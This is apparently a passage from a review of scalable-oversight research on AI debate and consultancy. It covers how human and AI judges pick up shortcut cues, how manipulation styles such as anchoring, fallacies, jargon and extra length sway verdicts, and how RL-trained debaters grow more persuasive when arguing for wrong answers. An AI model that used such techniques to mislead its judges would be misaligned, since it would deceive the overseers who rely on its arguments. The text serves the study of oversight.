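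Other explanations are harder to defend. One judge in the second pilot believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence however the judge phrased the question. Working through the program confirms that the consultant's answer was correct, but its evidence contained a mistake that someone who cannot program would be unlikely to see. The New York participants had complained about GPT-4's repetition, whereas this judge took repetition for consistency and trusted it. One case is too few to tell whether trusting or distrusting repetition would be right more often.

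Whether the model could answer the question also mattered. On easy questions, Claude 3 Opus often refused to argue for the wrong output or switched sides. It did this less on harder questions, but the honest debaters also made more mistakes there. The author thought that dishonest experts might be slightly less consistent than honest ones and that judges sometimes relied on this, but honest debaters were inconsistent so often that it was unclear how useful the cue was. Cues of this kind are weakest on questions that are hard for the model, where oversight matters most.

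While preparing the pilots, the researchers also found that giving honest and dishonest debaters different instructions always led to visible differences in style or formatting. Judges who saw enough of these debates could have learned to recognize the formatting and ignore the argument, so the researchers gave both sides the same instructions in the pilots.

### How quickly the tells can disappear

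The main test by Khan and colleagues began in December 2023, a few months after Michael and colleagues had finished collecting data, and the pattern with AI consultants was reversed. Judges did worse when the consultant argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. The consultant was the newer GPT-4-Turbo, using the most persuasive of its sixteen drafts. The judges and the rules also differed, so the model may not be the only cause. But in a follow-up run, weaker models, including GPT-3.5, produced a smaller gap between honest and dishonest consultants, which suggests that the model's skill contributed a lot to the reversal.

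In trials with language models as judges, choosing among drafts helped consultants with the wrong answer more than consultants with the right one. The researchers suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve when they must deceive. Ansh Radhakrishnan reports in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* that debaters based on Claude 2 also won more often after reinforcement learning had rewarded them for convincing a judge model. He had hoped to rule out some failures before that training began, including debaters refusing to argue for the wrong answer.

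All these models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results cannot settle whether the stronger models of 2026 still give themselves away, and the answer may differ from model to model. Honesty training may make even a capable model reluctant to lie. That reluctance would be welcome in itself, but it would make the model a poor stand-in for the willing and skilled deceiver that oversight researchers worry about. One suggestion from the code pilots was to use a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained against lying or misleading. If such a model were the expert, asking for a summary and waiting for a slip would be of little use to a judge.

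### Explanations after the fact

The feedback list records what judges believed had worked, which may differ from what influenced their decisions. After every session, participants in the New York study filled in a form that asked judges to explain why they had got the answer right or wrong. By then they had seen the correct answer, so a judge who had guessed correctly could easily remember a good reason for the guess, and a judge who had been wrong could blame whichever feature of the debate now looked suspicious.

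The survey by Khan and colleagues has a different weakness. After one of the trial runs, 16 of the 21 judges answered a questionnaire, and 13 of them (81%) said they mostly relied on quotations. These judges had kept their places partly because they explained their decisions well, and quotations are the reason researchers would most like to hear. The answer also doesn't show whether judges read the quotations or counted them. None of the 16 said they usually made up their minds after the first round, but the survey did not compare this with their behavior.

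One experiment suggests that judges' written explanations may leave something out. The same team trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on debates from the New York study. Its accuracy rose when it learned to predict only the correct answer, but fell when it learned to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. The researchers think the model was bad at deliberating. The judges' reasons may also have been incomplete, or written to justify decisions they had already made, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

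Shared coaching weakens the evidence further, because the 19 judges did not arrive at their advice independently. A few may have noticed, or thought they noticed, that GPT-4 quotes little when it lies, and the rest may have adopted the rule because it sounded right. Members of the research team ran the sessions and also judged, so their own theories about GPT-4 could have entered the list in the same way. Any error in the rule would then affect many judges at once, and their agreement would be weak evidence that it was true.

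Another problem is that the sessions reviewed debates that had gone wrong. Participants were likely to discuss cues that had misled judges but could miss cues that had led to correct verdicts, even if judges relied on those more. The same people also served as both judges and experts, so discussing how to expose a dishonest consultant taught future dishonest consultants what to avoid.

The published results do not compare verdicts from before and after the sessions, so nobody knows whether the advice improved accuracy or even changed what judges did. The transcripts could be more informative than the judges' accounts, because they record how much each expert quoted and how the judge's probabilities moved in response. If judges followed their own rule about quotations, they should have become less confident in a GPT-4 debater after turns in which it quoted little, whichever answer it was defending.

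## Experiments that change length, order or wording and hold the facts fixed

Researchers can write versions of a debate that differ in one feature, show each version to different people and compare the verdicts, instead of relying on judges' own accounts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 369 judges, reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

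Their debates are about four short detective stories. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a necklace disappears from a hostess's bedroom during a dinner party. One AI debater accuses the culprit, a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet. The other accuses a colonel with large coat pockets, the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. The judge sees only the debate, never the story.

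Each debate has six turns. Both sides recount facts that favor them, then both make their accusations, then both answer each other. The researchers generated one plain debate for each of four stories. To make a manipulated version, they regenerated one side's accusation and rebuttal in a particular style and kept the other side's words unchanged. They used four manipulations. For each story, they made two versions of each manipulation for the side with the right answer and two for the side with the wrong answer, for a total of 68 debates including the plain ones.

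| Manipulation | What the debater does | Shift toward that side, in points (95% range) | Judges who identified the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one fact from the opening as the standard that later evidence must outweigh | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) | 32% |
| Fallacies | Uses one of seven kinds of faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) | 24% |
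| Jargon | Gives ordinary facts legal or forensic labels | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) | 28% |
| Extra length | Adds a second supporting reason with its own facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) | 35% |

Because each manipulation favored the right answer as often as the wrong one, it had a cue validity of 50%, no better than chance.

The judges came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. They practiced on one short debate with feedback, then judged one real debate without feedback and earned a 50-cent bonus if they chose correctly. Of the 400 who finished, the researchers dropped 29 for reading implausibly fast and two for failing to recall what the story was about. That left 72 judges of plain debates and 297 of manipulated ones.

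### How far the verdicts moved

Judges chose the manipulated side in 59% of the manipulated debates, about nine points more often than if the manipulation had made no difference. To estimate the effect, Liu and colleagues used the model

P(first speaker wins) = σ(α + βX),

where σ converts any number into a probability, and X is 1 if the first speaker's arguments are manipulated, −1 if the second speaker's are, and 0 in a plain debate. The fitted values, α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, imply that the first speaker wins 69.3% of the time when manipulated and 52.0% when the opponent is. Half of that difference is the reported shift of 8.6 points, with a 95% range of 2.9 to 14.2. They halved it because moving the manipulation from one side to the other both takes it away from one debater and gives it to the opponent.

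Judges were right roughly 60% of the time when the manipulation favored the right answer and 43% of the time when it favored the wrong one, as calculated from the published figures.

The plain debates fit the model less well. Judges chose the first speaker in 71% of plain debates, 67% of debates where the first speaker's arguments were manipulated, and 50% of debates where the second speaker's were. So manipulating the first speaker's arguments didn't help that speaker, and the whole effect came from manipulating the second speaker's. This could be chance, because the figure for plain debates has a margin of error of about ten points. The main result depends mostly on comparing the two kinds of manipulated debate, which is more reliable because each has about 150 judges.

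These judges were also close to guessing, with about 51% accuracy in both plain and manipulated debates, far below the debate results in the two QuALITY studies. They couldn't question the debaters, and the rival suspects were chosen to be tempting. People with little evidence are probably easier to sway, so the same manipulations might have less effect on judges who have good evidence to check.

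### Extra length

Adding length produced the largest shift, 11.1 points, but with only 72 judges it wasn't significant on its own (p = 0.052, or 0.209 after correcting for four tests). The other three manipulations weren't individually significant either. The four effects did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.956), so the experiment supports the claim that such manipulations work in general but doesn't show which has the largest effect.

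The length manipulation also changed the content, because the longer argument contained a second reason with supporting facts. Preferring the side with more reasons is often sensible, so some of the 11 points may reflect judges weighing evidence rather than responding to length. Padding a single reason with empty sentences would have isolated the effect of length better. The jargon manipulation avoids this problem because it adds no facts, but its effect is just as uncertain.

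Feedback can strengthen a judge's existing preference for longer arguments. Suppose a judge with nothing else to go on votes for the longer side 61% of the time, as the estimate implies, and works on a dataset where the longer side is right in 70% of cases. The judge's accuracy will be about 54% at first. If feedback teaches the judge to always vote for the longer side, accuracy will rise to 70%, and the judge will appear to have learned to judge debates. On a new dataset where the longer side is right in only 30% of cases, the judge will score 30%, compared with about 46% under the original mild preference.

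The judge in that example already has a preference about length and only needs to see it confirmed. A cue that seemed irrelevant or suspicious at first would probably take more cases to learn, though none of these experiments measured how many.

### Few judges noticed

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed biased debating, meaning a style or way of reasoning that might sway a judge. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also named the type of manipulation. If everyone who reported bias had picked a side at random, about 28% would have been right. The form also allowed "both" and "neither," so some of those who named a side may have done better than chance, but not by much.

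Judges who named the manipulated side had voted for it less often than other judges did (48% against 63%). The researchers suggest that people who recognize a manipulation may discount the argument. But the question came after the verdict, and people who have just voted against a debater may be more likely to call that debater biased. Either way, these judges were no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%). Half of the manipulated arguments were for the right answer, so distrusting them would not improve accuracy.

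Self-rated expertise didn't help either. Judges who reported more experience of judging debates, taking part in them or solving mysteries were no more accurate. Judges who said they knew detective puzzles well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they knew them little, but this is a borderline result among many comparisons and could be chance. Familiarity with the particular manipulation in a debate had no detectable effect on whether judges followed it (estimated odds ratio 1.00, range 0.87 to 1.14).

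A list of advice like the one from the New York participants will probably miss cues that judges don't notice, but feedback could still strengthen those cues' influence. If long arguments keep turning out to be right, a judge may come to find them more convincing without forming any rule about length. This is an inference from people's failure to notice a cue in a single debate, but judges who see a hundred debates may well start to notice.

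The results on expertise suggest that warning judges about common biases would protect them only weakly. However, reporting familiarity with a bias is different from having practiced spotting it, and nobody in the experiment received such practice.

Judges whose written explanations relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Much of this gap comes from differences between the stories. In *The Diamond Necklace*, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, those who relied on it did slightly worse than the rest. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from manipulation, since 31 of the 45 who did so in manipulated debates voted for the manipulated side. Only two of the eight judges who pointed to a contradiction chose that side, but eight people are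 too few to show much.

### Speaking order and the problem of four stories

Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, 75% versus 32%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first speaker has an advantage.

The speaking order never changed within a story, so differences in difficulty between the stories could also explain the result. The accuser of the real culprit always spoke first in *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and *The Diamond Necklace*, and second in *The Missing Briefcase* and *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy*. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on the first pair, and 29% and 51% on the second.

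*The Missing Briefcase* shows why difficulty is a plausible explanation. In the story, a thief poses as one of four porters on a train, and the solution is the slightly aloof one with the well-pressed uniform. The rival suspect is another porter who seems too elegant for the job, and a judge could easily choose him regardless of who spoke first. One judge who got the case wrong admitted to going by gut feeling, having identified with the real thief's reserved manner.

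Balancing the order across stories ensures that the first speaker is not right more often overall. Separating the effect of order from that of difficulty would require showing each debate in both orders. Khan and colleagues' naive judges also favored one position, but it was an answer's position on the screen, so the result is weak evidence that speaking first is an advantage.

If people do favor the first speaker, feedback will strengthen that preference in datasets where the honest debater usually speaks first. Where the honest debater usually speaks second, judges will have to overcome it before they can learn the opposite rule, and their early mistakes will look like ordinary inexperience. If the advantage is only an effect of difficulty, judges will start with no preference but can still learn either rule from feedback. Someone who practiced only on the two stories where the culprit's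 accuser spoke first could learn to trust first speakers, and someone who practiced on the other two could learn to distrust them.

### Debates that had already moved an AI judge

Six language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged the plain and manipulated versions of each debate before any person saw the manipulated one. Liu and colleagues kept the manipulated version only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed in the other direction. Otherwise they generated a new version and tested that.

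So the 8.6 points come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge. Differences in length or vocabulary that occur in a dataset by accident could influence people less. If so, a person training as a judge on such a dataset would start with a weaker preference than the experiment suggests.

However, training a debater to win would select its arguments in a similar way, as happened when a model chose among the drafts of Khan and colleagues' debaters. The screened figure may therefore be the better guide for an adversary searching for what works on judges. But the researchers told the models which tricks to use, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would discover them on its own in training.

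Each person judged only one debate, so the experiment measures how susceptible people are when they arrive. Nobody in it could have learned that long arguments tend to win, because nobody saw a second real debate or the answer to the first. The design keeps one case from affecting the next, but it can't show whether feedback would increase that initial susceptibility, reduce it or leave it unchanged.

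### A cue that one debate cannot teach

A dataset can also contain a strong cue that people do not use when they start judging. The questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) seem to contain one, though the researchers were studying something else. They wrote pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, basing one statement in each pair on a true general belief about the topic and the other on a false one. In all ten topics, the true belief is that people have achieved something or are making progress toward it, and the false belief is that they have not or cannot. In one pair, for example, one statement is that McKinsey estimates there will be 2,000 to 5,000 working quantum computers by 2030, and the other is that it estimates the first one will be developed by then.

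A judge who always chose the statement that assumed success would therefore be right almost every time without reading any arguments. People did not seem to start with this rule, since judges across the human experiments picked the true statement only about 48% of the time before any arguments. That figure is partly by design, because the researchers balanced the sample between people with true and false general beliefs where necessary. Each judge saw only one debate, so they could not learn the rule from it. With feedback on fifty such questions, many probably would learn it, and their accuracy could approach 100% for reasons unrelated to debate. Carro and colleagues did not test this.

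Their main result for people is more reassuring. Among 92 people who read one debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028), while consultancy did not improve accuracy. The researchers told debaters to stay within 100 words per turn and prepared each debate in both orders. Length and order were therefore poor clues to the right answer and are unlikely to explain the gain. The researchers did not analyze which features of the arguments changed people's minds.

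People also bring with them the habit of using agreement with their own opinion as a cue. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical views, and had them judge whether claims about the disease were true. In consultancy, the consultant argued for the judge's initial answer in about half the sessions. As calculated from the published figures, judges' final answers matched the consultant's 86% of the time when the consultant agreed with their first opinion and 60% when the consultant disagreed.

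Judges' initial answers were right a little over 60% of the time, so following their first opinion was a fairly good rule here. A judge who got feedback on these claims could learn to trust that opinion more, which would be the wrong lesson for a subject where the judge's beliefs were mostly mistaken. In debate, where judges heard both sides, accuracy rose from 63% to 70%, so they did not just keep their first answers.

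Before the experiment, Rahman and colleagues had also tried to remove stylistic "tells," meaning wording that gives away whether a claim is true. They used GPT-4o to screen the claims and then checked the selection by hand. This screening catches only the tells that the model and the researchers can detect, and a person who judges many claims with feedback might find others.

### Where AI judges differ from people

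Many debate experiments use language models as judges because they are cheap and fast. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges picked longer arguments more often and that swapping the positions of the two answers changed some verdicts. More recently, Carro and colleagues tested the effect of order by using each debate in both orders, which avoids the problem with the four detective stories.

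Three small open models were much more accurate when the correct argument came first. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time with the correct argument first and 42% with it second. For Google's Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 68% and 27%. Both models therefore chose the first argument in about 70% of cases. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B was similar, though its figures come from runs in which the researchers had given it a belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, showed no significant effect of order. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a bias toward the second speaker in debates where the debaters took turns. An AI judge's preference for the first or second argument therefore depends on the model and the debate format, so one model's result can't be assumed to apply to other models, and even less to people.

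The six models that screened the detective debates also disagreed with the human judges. In the four plain debates, the models chose the first speaker in only nine of 24 verdicts, while people chose that speaker 71% of the time. The models were right more often when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke second, the reverse of the pattern for people. Liu and colleagues left out the comparison they had planned between human and AI judges, and four debates are too few for a firm one. Still, a pilot with these models would have misled an experimenter about how people would judge the same debates.

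The models also differed widely in how often they changed their verdicts. Each could switch to the manipulated side in only 32 of the 64 manipulated debates, because it had already chosen that side in the plain version of the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview switched in four of the 32, GPT-5.4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 24. These rates are somewhat inflated because only debates that changed at least one verdict were kept, but that doesn't explain a sixfold difference between models that judged the same debates. GPT-5.4 switched more often than the older and smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, which did so in 16, so a newer model is not necessarily harder to sway.

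Debate also affects people and models with false beliefs differently. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who began with a false general belief were right 20% of the time before the debate and 44% after it. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%. The instruction may work more like a role the model keeps playing than an opinion it could give up. Without any instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before it read the debate, so it mostly knew the answers already and was a poor substitute for a judge who depends on the debaters.

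Similar overall accuracy does not show that two kinds of judges use the same cues. In the COVID-19 study, an ordinary AI judge was right 69.8% of the time and people 70.1% of the time after debate. When Rahman and colleagues gave the AI judges personas that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, the judges' accuracy rose to 78.5%, moving further from people's accuracy.

AI judges are still useful for finding possible cues. The manipulations that Liu and colleagues selected with models swayed people in the same direction, which suggests that models and people respond to some of the same cues. But the models judged each debate with no memory of earlier cases and no feedback, so their verdicts cannot show how a person's use of a cue changes with practice. A model trained on judged debates could learn cues, but it might not learn the same ones as a person, or learn them at the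 same speed.

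## How shortcuts distort the measured gain of a protocol

If feedback teaches judges to follow a cue, the effect on a protocol's measured gain depends on which of the two accuracy scores the cue raises.

Suppose a judge settles a share k of two-option questions from the evidence, always correctly, and flips a coin on the rest. The judge's accuracy is then

A = k + (1 − k)/2.

Now suppose the judge follows a cue on the remaining questions instead of flipping a coin, and the cue is right in a share v of them. Accuracy becomes

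A = k + (1 − k)v,

an increase of (1 − k)(v − ½). With k = 0.5, a judge who flips a coin scores 75%. A judge with a cue of 70% validity scores 85%, although this judge gets no more out of the evidence. On new questions where the same cue is right only 30% of the time, the score falls to 65%, ten points below that of a judge who never learned the cue.

The cue's validity matters here only on questions that the evidence did not settle, where it may be lower than it is overall. Honest debaters probably quote most when the story offers them the best evidence, and a judge could settle many of those questions by reading the quotations. Suppose the evidence settles half the questions and the judge would otherwise guess on the rest. If the side with more quotations is right on 80% of the settled questions and 60% of the others, the cue's overall validity is 70%, but it adds only five points to accuracy.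 It would add ten if its validity were also 70% on the unsettled questions.

A judge may also follow the cue when the evidence points the other way. If the judge follows the cue over the evidence on a fifth of the questions that the evidence would have settled, the judge scores 82% on the original questions and 58% on the new ones. In the original experiment, this judge would still look better than one who ignored the cue.

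### Inflated, shrunken and hidden gains

In this example, judges settle 70% of the questions under the protocol and 50% under the comparison condition. The table shows what an experimenter would measure if a cue with 70% validity worked in different conditions.

| Where the cue works | Accuracy under the protocol | Accuracy in the comparison | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
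| Only under the protocol | 91% | 75% | 16 points |
| In both conditions | 91% | 85% | 6 points |
| Only in the comparison | 85% | 85% | 0 points |

A cue that exists only under the protocol inflates the measured gain, and can make a protocol that doesn't help appear to. If judges settled half of the questions in both conditions, the cue would make a useless protocol look ten points better than its comparison. Debate might contain such cues, because a judge can compare which debater quotes more or sounds surer, while a judge with one consultant has no such comparison to make. This is a guess, since nobody has measured how much judges use these comparisons.

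When a cue works in both conditions, its effect cancels out only if the protocol makes no real difference. Otherwise it shrinks the measured gain, because the judge in the weaker condition has more unsettled questions where the cue can help. A misleading cue increases the measured gain. With a validity of 30% in both conditions, the scores would be 79% and 65%, and the gain would grow to 14 points.

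Cues in the wording of the answer options belong in this group, because judges see the options under every protocol. Khan and colleagues' naive judges scored 60%, and their debate judges scored 88%. If the debate judges guessed as accurately as the naive judges on the questions the debate didn't settle, they settled 70% of the questions from the debate. If they guessed at random, they settled 76%.

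In the study by Michael and colleagues, the benefit of debate over consultancy with GPT-4 may have been hidden. Judges were right in 80% of consultancy sessions with GPT-4 and in 78% of debates between two copies of it, so adding an opponent seemed not to help, whereas with human debaters it added ten points. But GPT-4 lied so unconvincingly as a consultant that judges usually caught it. Suppose an opponent was worth ten points here too, and judges without such giveaways would have scored 68% in consultancy. They could have reached that score by settling 36% of the questions from the evidence and guessing on the rest with 50% accuracy. A cue that was right on 69% of those remaining questions would have raised their score to 80%.

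This explanation is plausible because GPT-4 tended to give itself away when a judge asked about the other answer. However, judges could ask the same question in a debate, so the cue was probably available there too. Debate with GPT-4 may also have been weak because the model quoted little and hardly answered its opponent. Michael and colleagues add that they may not have worked hard enough on the model's prompt. With 76 consultancies and 87 debates, the margin of error on the difference is more than 12 points either way, so chance alone could have hidden a gain of ten points.

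### Whether the judges saw enough cases

A judge needs feedback to find out that a cue works. Imagine a judge who keeps a tally of how often the cue was right, like a statistician. The judge wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a worthless cue and an 80% chance of recognizing a good one. The number of cases required is about

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(v(1 − v))) / (v − 0.5)]²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for those two risks. For a cue of 70% validity, n is about 37. For one of 60% validity it is about 153, and for an obvious giveaway that is right nine times in ten it is about eight. These numbers count only the cases in which the cue points to one of the answers. If it does so in 60% of sessions, the 37 cases take about 62 sessions to collect.

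Neither team measured what its judges learned, so we can only infer it from the feedback they received. The judges in the New York study saw the correct answer after each of the 413 sessions, an average of about 22 for each of the 19 participants. If we also count the sessions in which they were debaters or consultants, the average is about 43. That is enough to detect a strong cue in the questions or in the habits of human debaters, but not a weak one. The average judge had fewer than nine sessions with GPT-4, enough to notice only an obvious giveaway.

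However, the participants reviewed failed sessions together. If the group had kept a careful tally, all 163 sessions with GPT-4 would have been just enough to establish a cue of 60% validity, but nothing suggests that it kept one.

Khan and colleagues gave their judges no feedback after the initial training, to reduce learning effects. The 24 training questions were enough to establish only cues with a validity of about 74% or higher. The judges went on to make 6,476 judgments, but had few chances to discover which of their habits worked. Learned cues are therefore less likely to explain this study's results than the New York study's.

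The calculation is only a rough guide because people don't reason like statisticians. A judge who already suspects that liars quote little may need just two or three cases to feel sure. Judges also consider many cues at once, and someone who tested twenty worthless ones by this standard would accept one on average. A worthless cue does no harm when the judge would otherwise have guessed at random, but it lowers accuracy when the judge follows it over the evidence. Participants also varied widely around the averages, and some worked much faster than others and handled more sessions.

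### Deferring to the model

Judges don't have to learn some cues because the experimenter tells them. If people know that an AI model is usually right, they can accept its answer whenever they are unsure. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI, 2026) suggests that this habit explains part of an influential positive result.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. The participants did better than people alone or the model alone. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, where people had only five minutes to consult the story each question was about. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, and the researchers thought these strategies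 had contributed to the gain.

A person and a model can together outscore either one alone without any cross-examination. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answer to the others, where the model is right 70% of the time. The pair scores 82%. The person alone would score 55% by guessing among four options on the questions they don't know. If the model is right on 80% of the questions the person knows, it would score 74% alone. The model's answer works like the cue in the formula, and k here stands for what the person knew beforehand. If the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the pair scores the same as the model alone.

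Recchia and colleagues used data supplied by the original team to examine 399 attempts at MMLU questions by people who had the model's help. People sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly (p = 0.013). They did best when they sent none, and the odds of a correct answer fell by about 7% with each additional message. People who cleared the conversation and started again were also less likely to be right. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

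This fits the idea that people gained little from questioning the model, but it would also appear if questioning helped, because people talk longer about questions they find hard and get more of those wrong anyway. We can't tell from the data how they would have done on the same questions with fewer messages. The explanation also doesn't apply to the QuALITY half of the experiment, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Few people can know the answer to a question about a story they have had no time to read, so the gain there must come from something else.

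Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own with two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. In the first, each of 192 people answered four questions with the help of an AI model that was right 75% of the time by itself. Those who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model alone. In *Confirmation bias*, a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that reading both arguments raised accuracy on questions that the model got wrong.

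The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or about 16 hours each. They first gave their own estimate, then saw GPT-4's answer, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always right. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference. Accepting every GPT-4 answer would have given a score of 75%.

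Research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Many said they assumed the model was correct because they had found nothing to contradict it. Experts who reviewed the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly thought only 39% of its research suggestions would have led a non-expert toward the right answer.

Always trusting a model that is right three times out of four is a sensible way to earn a high score, but a judge who does so catches none of the model's errors, which is the purpose of oversight. The overall score hides this failure because errors make up only a quarter of the cases. Recchia and colleagues warn that their results apply only to the simple protocols they tested, which did not include debate over several rounds, and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general.

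### Consultancy arrived in June

Some differences between conditions come from the order in which researchers added the conditions. Michael and colleagues began running debates in February and added consultancy in June, so the ten-point gap between the two protocols combines the effect of having an opponent with the effect of four months of practice.

Practice could have distorted the gap in either direction. By June, many judges knew the question writers' habits better than anyone had in February. If this gave them a cue that was right 60% of the time and that judges in the earlier debates lacked, the 74% accuracy in consultancy would have been 67.5% without it, and the true gain from debate would be about 16 points instead of ten. Such a strong cue is unlikely, because the judges' opening estimates stayed close to 50–50.

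On the other hand, the judges were still beginners at consultancy during the comparison, while the consultants had months of practice at persuading the same judges. Both facts would lower accuracy in consultancy and make debate look better than it is.

The researchers acknowledge the problem and offer partial checks. Their statistical model implies that an average judge would be 86% accurate in human debate and 75% accurate in human consultancy, so the gap does not come from better judges happening to work on debates. Verdicts also varied about as much within a single story or question as across the whole dataset, which makes it unlikely that an easy batch of stories produced the gap. But the model has no term for the date or for how many sessions a judge had already completed, so although it can correct for a change in who was judging, it cannot correct for what the same judges learned during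 the experiment.

Even a small distortion could change the statistical conclusion. The published percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in 154 human debates and 25 in 96 human consultancies. If judges had been right in one more consultancy, the p-value would have risen from 0.04 to about 0.07.

Better evidence for the gap comes from Khan and colleagues, who found one of the same size under better-controlled conditions. Each judge had four weeks to answer one batch of 47 questions, so no protocol was introduced months before another. Debate beat consultancy clearly when judges could not interact with the experts (p = 0.001) and narrowly when they could (p = 0.048). The order in which the New York team introduced its protocols may have changed the size of its gap, but it is probably not the only cause.

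### What consultancy is a baseline for

Even a perfectly timed comparison with consultancy might not tell us much. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that this comparison makes debate look good too easily. In half of consultancies, the judge hears only the wrong side, so they say that finding debate better is much the same as finding that it is better to hear both sides. They credit an earlier version of this point to Kenton and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind.

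A similar objection to the naive baseline is that a naive judge knows nothing about the story, while the judge of a debate reads quotations from it. The gain therefore includes the value of the extra information as well as that of the arguments. It is hard to say how much information a fair comparison would allow.

Their deeper objection is to judge accuracy itself as a measure. If an AI model chose its own answer and the judge always believed it, the judge would be more accurate than under most protocols, even though there would be no oversight. This is because current models are mostly truthful on questions they can answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, chose to argue for the correct answer to over 90% of a sample of school math problems.

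They propose to measure how much better an expert does by telling the truth. Let p₁ be the probability that the judge gives to the correct answer after hearing an expert argue for it, and p₂ the probability that the judge gives to the wrong answer after hearing an expert argue for that. The measure, which they name the agent score difference, is

ASD = log p₁ − log p₂.

If judges believe an honest expert with probability 0.8 and a liar with probability 0.6, the natural logs of those probabilities differ by about 0.29. When the difference is zero, lying persuades judges as well as honesty does.

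This solves the problem of the trusting judge, who believes the liar as readily as the honest expert and so produces a difference of zero, but it does not solve the problem of shortcuts. If the judge learns to recognize a nervous habit of the liar's, so that the probability of 0.6 falls to 0.4, the difference rises to 0.69 although the judge weighs evidence no better than before. An expert who trains against this judge could improve its score by becoming honest or just by losing the habit.

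The New York data illustrate the weakness. If we replace the judges' probabilities with the share of judges each consultant convinced, and assume consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, the difference is about 1.7 for GPT-4 and 0.8 for human consultants. Consultancy with GPT-4 would look like a much better incentive for honesty, but only because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges.

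Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school math problems, with stronger AI models as the experts and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. Debate did best, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. In the QuALITY experiments, by contrast, consultancy raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 78%. The math experiment was small and mainly demonstrated the method, so it provides little evidence about human judges.

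Michael and colleagues deliberately chose consultancy as a worst case. The consultant is equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, which gives judges the same starting point as in debate. They accept that a real model trained with human feedback would probably be right more than half of the time. They also let judges question the consultant, which makes the baseline stronger than a single argument that the judge cannot challenge.

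The even split also means that a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%, whereas a participant who always believed GPT-4 in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues see the even split as a shortcoming, because real supervisors will often know that the system is usually right and may trust it too much. They recommend open consultancy, in which the expert chooses which answer to defend, as the baseline. They knew of no published experiment in which a protocol had beaten it with human judges and a leading model as the expert. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this baseline depends on current models being honest, which future models may not be.

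Experimenters therefore need the even split as a baseline to test whether judges can resist a liar, and open consultancy to test whether a protocol adds anything to ordinary trust. A protocol could easily pass one test and fail the other.

### Two consultants instead of one

If the main advantage of debate is that judges hear both sides, two consultants who never read each other's arguments should do almost as well as two debaters. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) made this comparison on 433 hard QuALITY questions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, at different stages of training. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human judgments from the two debate studies.

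| Protocol | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Two speeches for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultancy for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Paired consultancy | Both consultancies side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides, and each side has read the other's opening speech | 77% |

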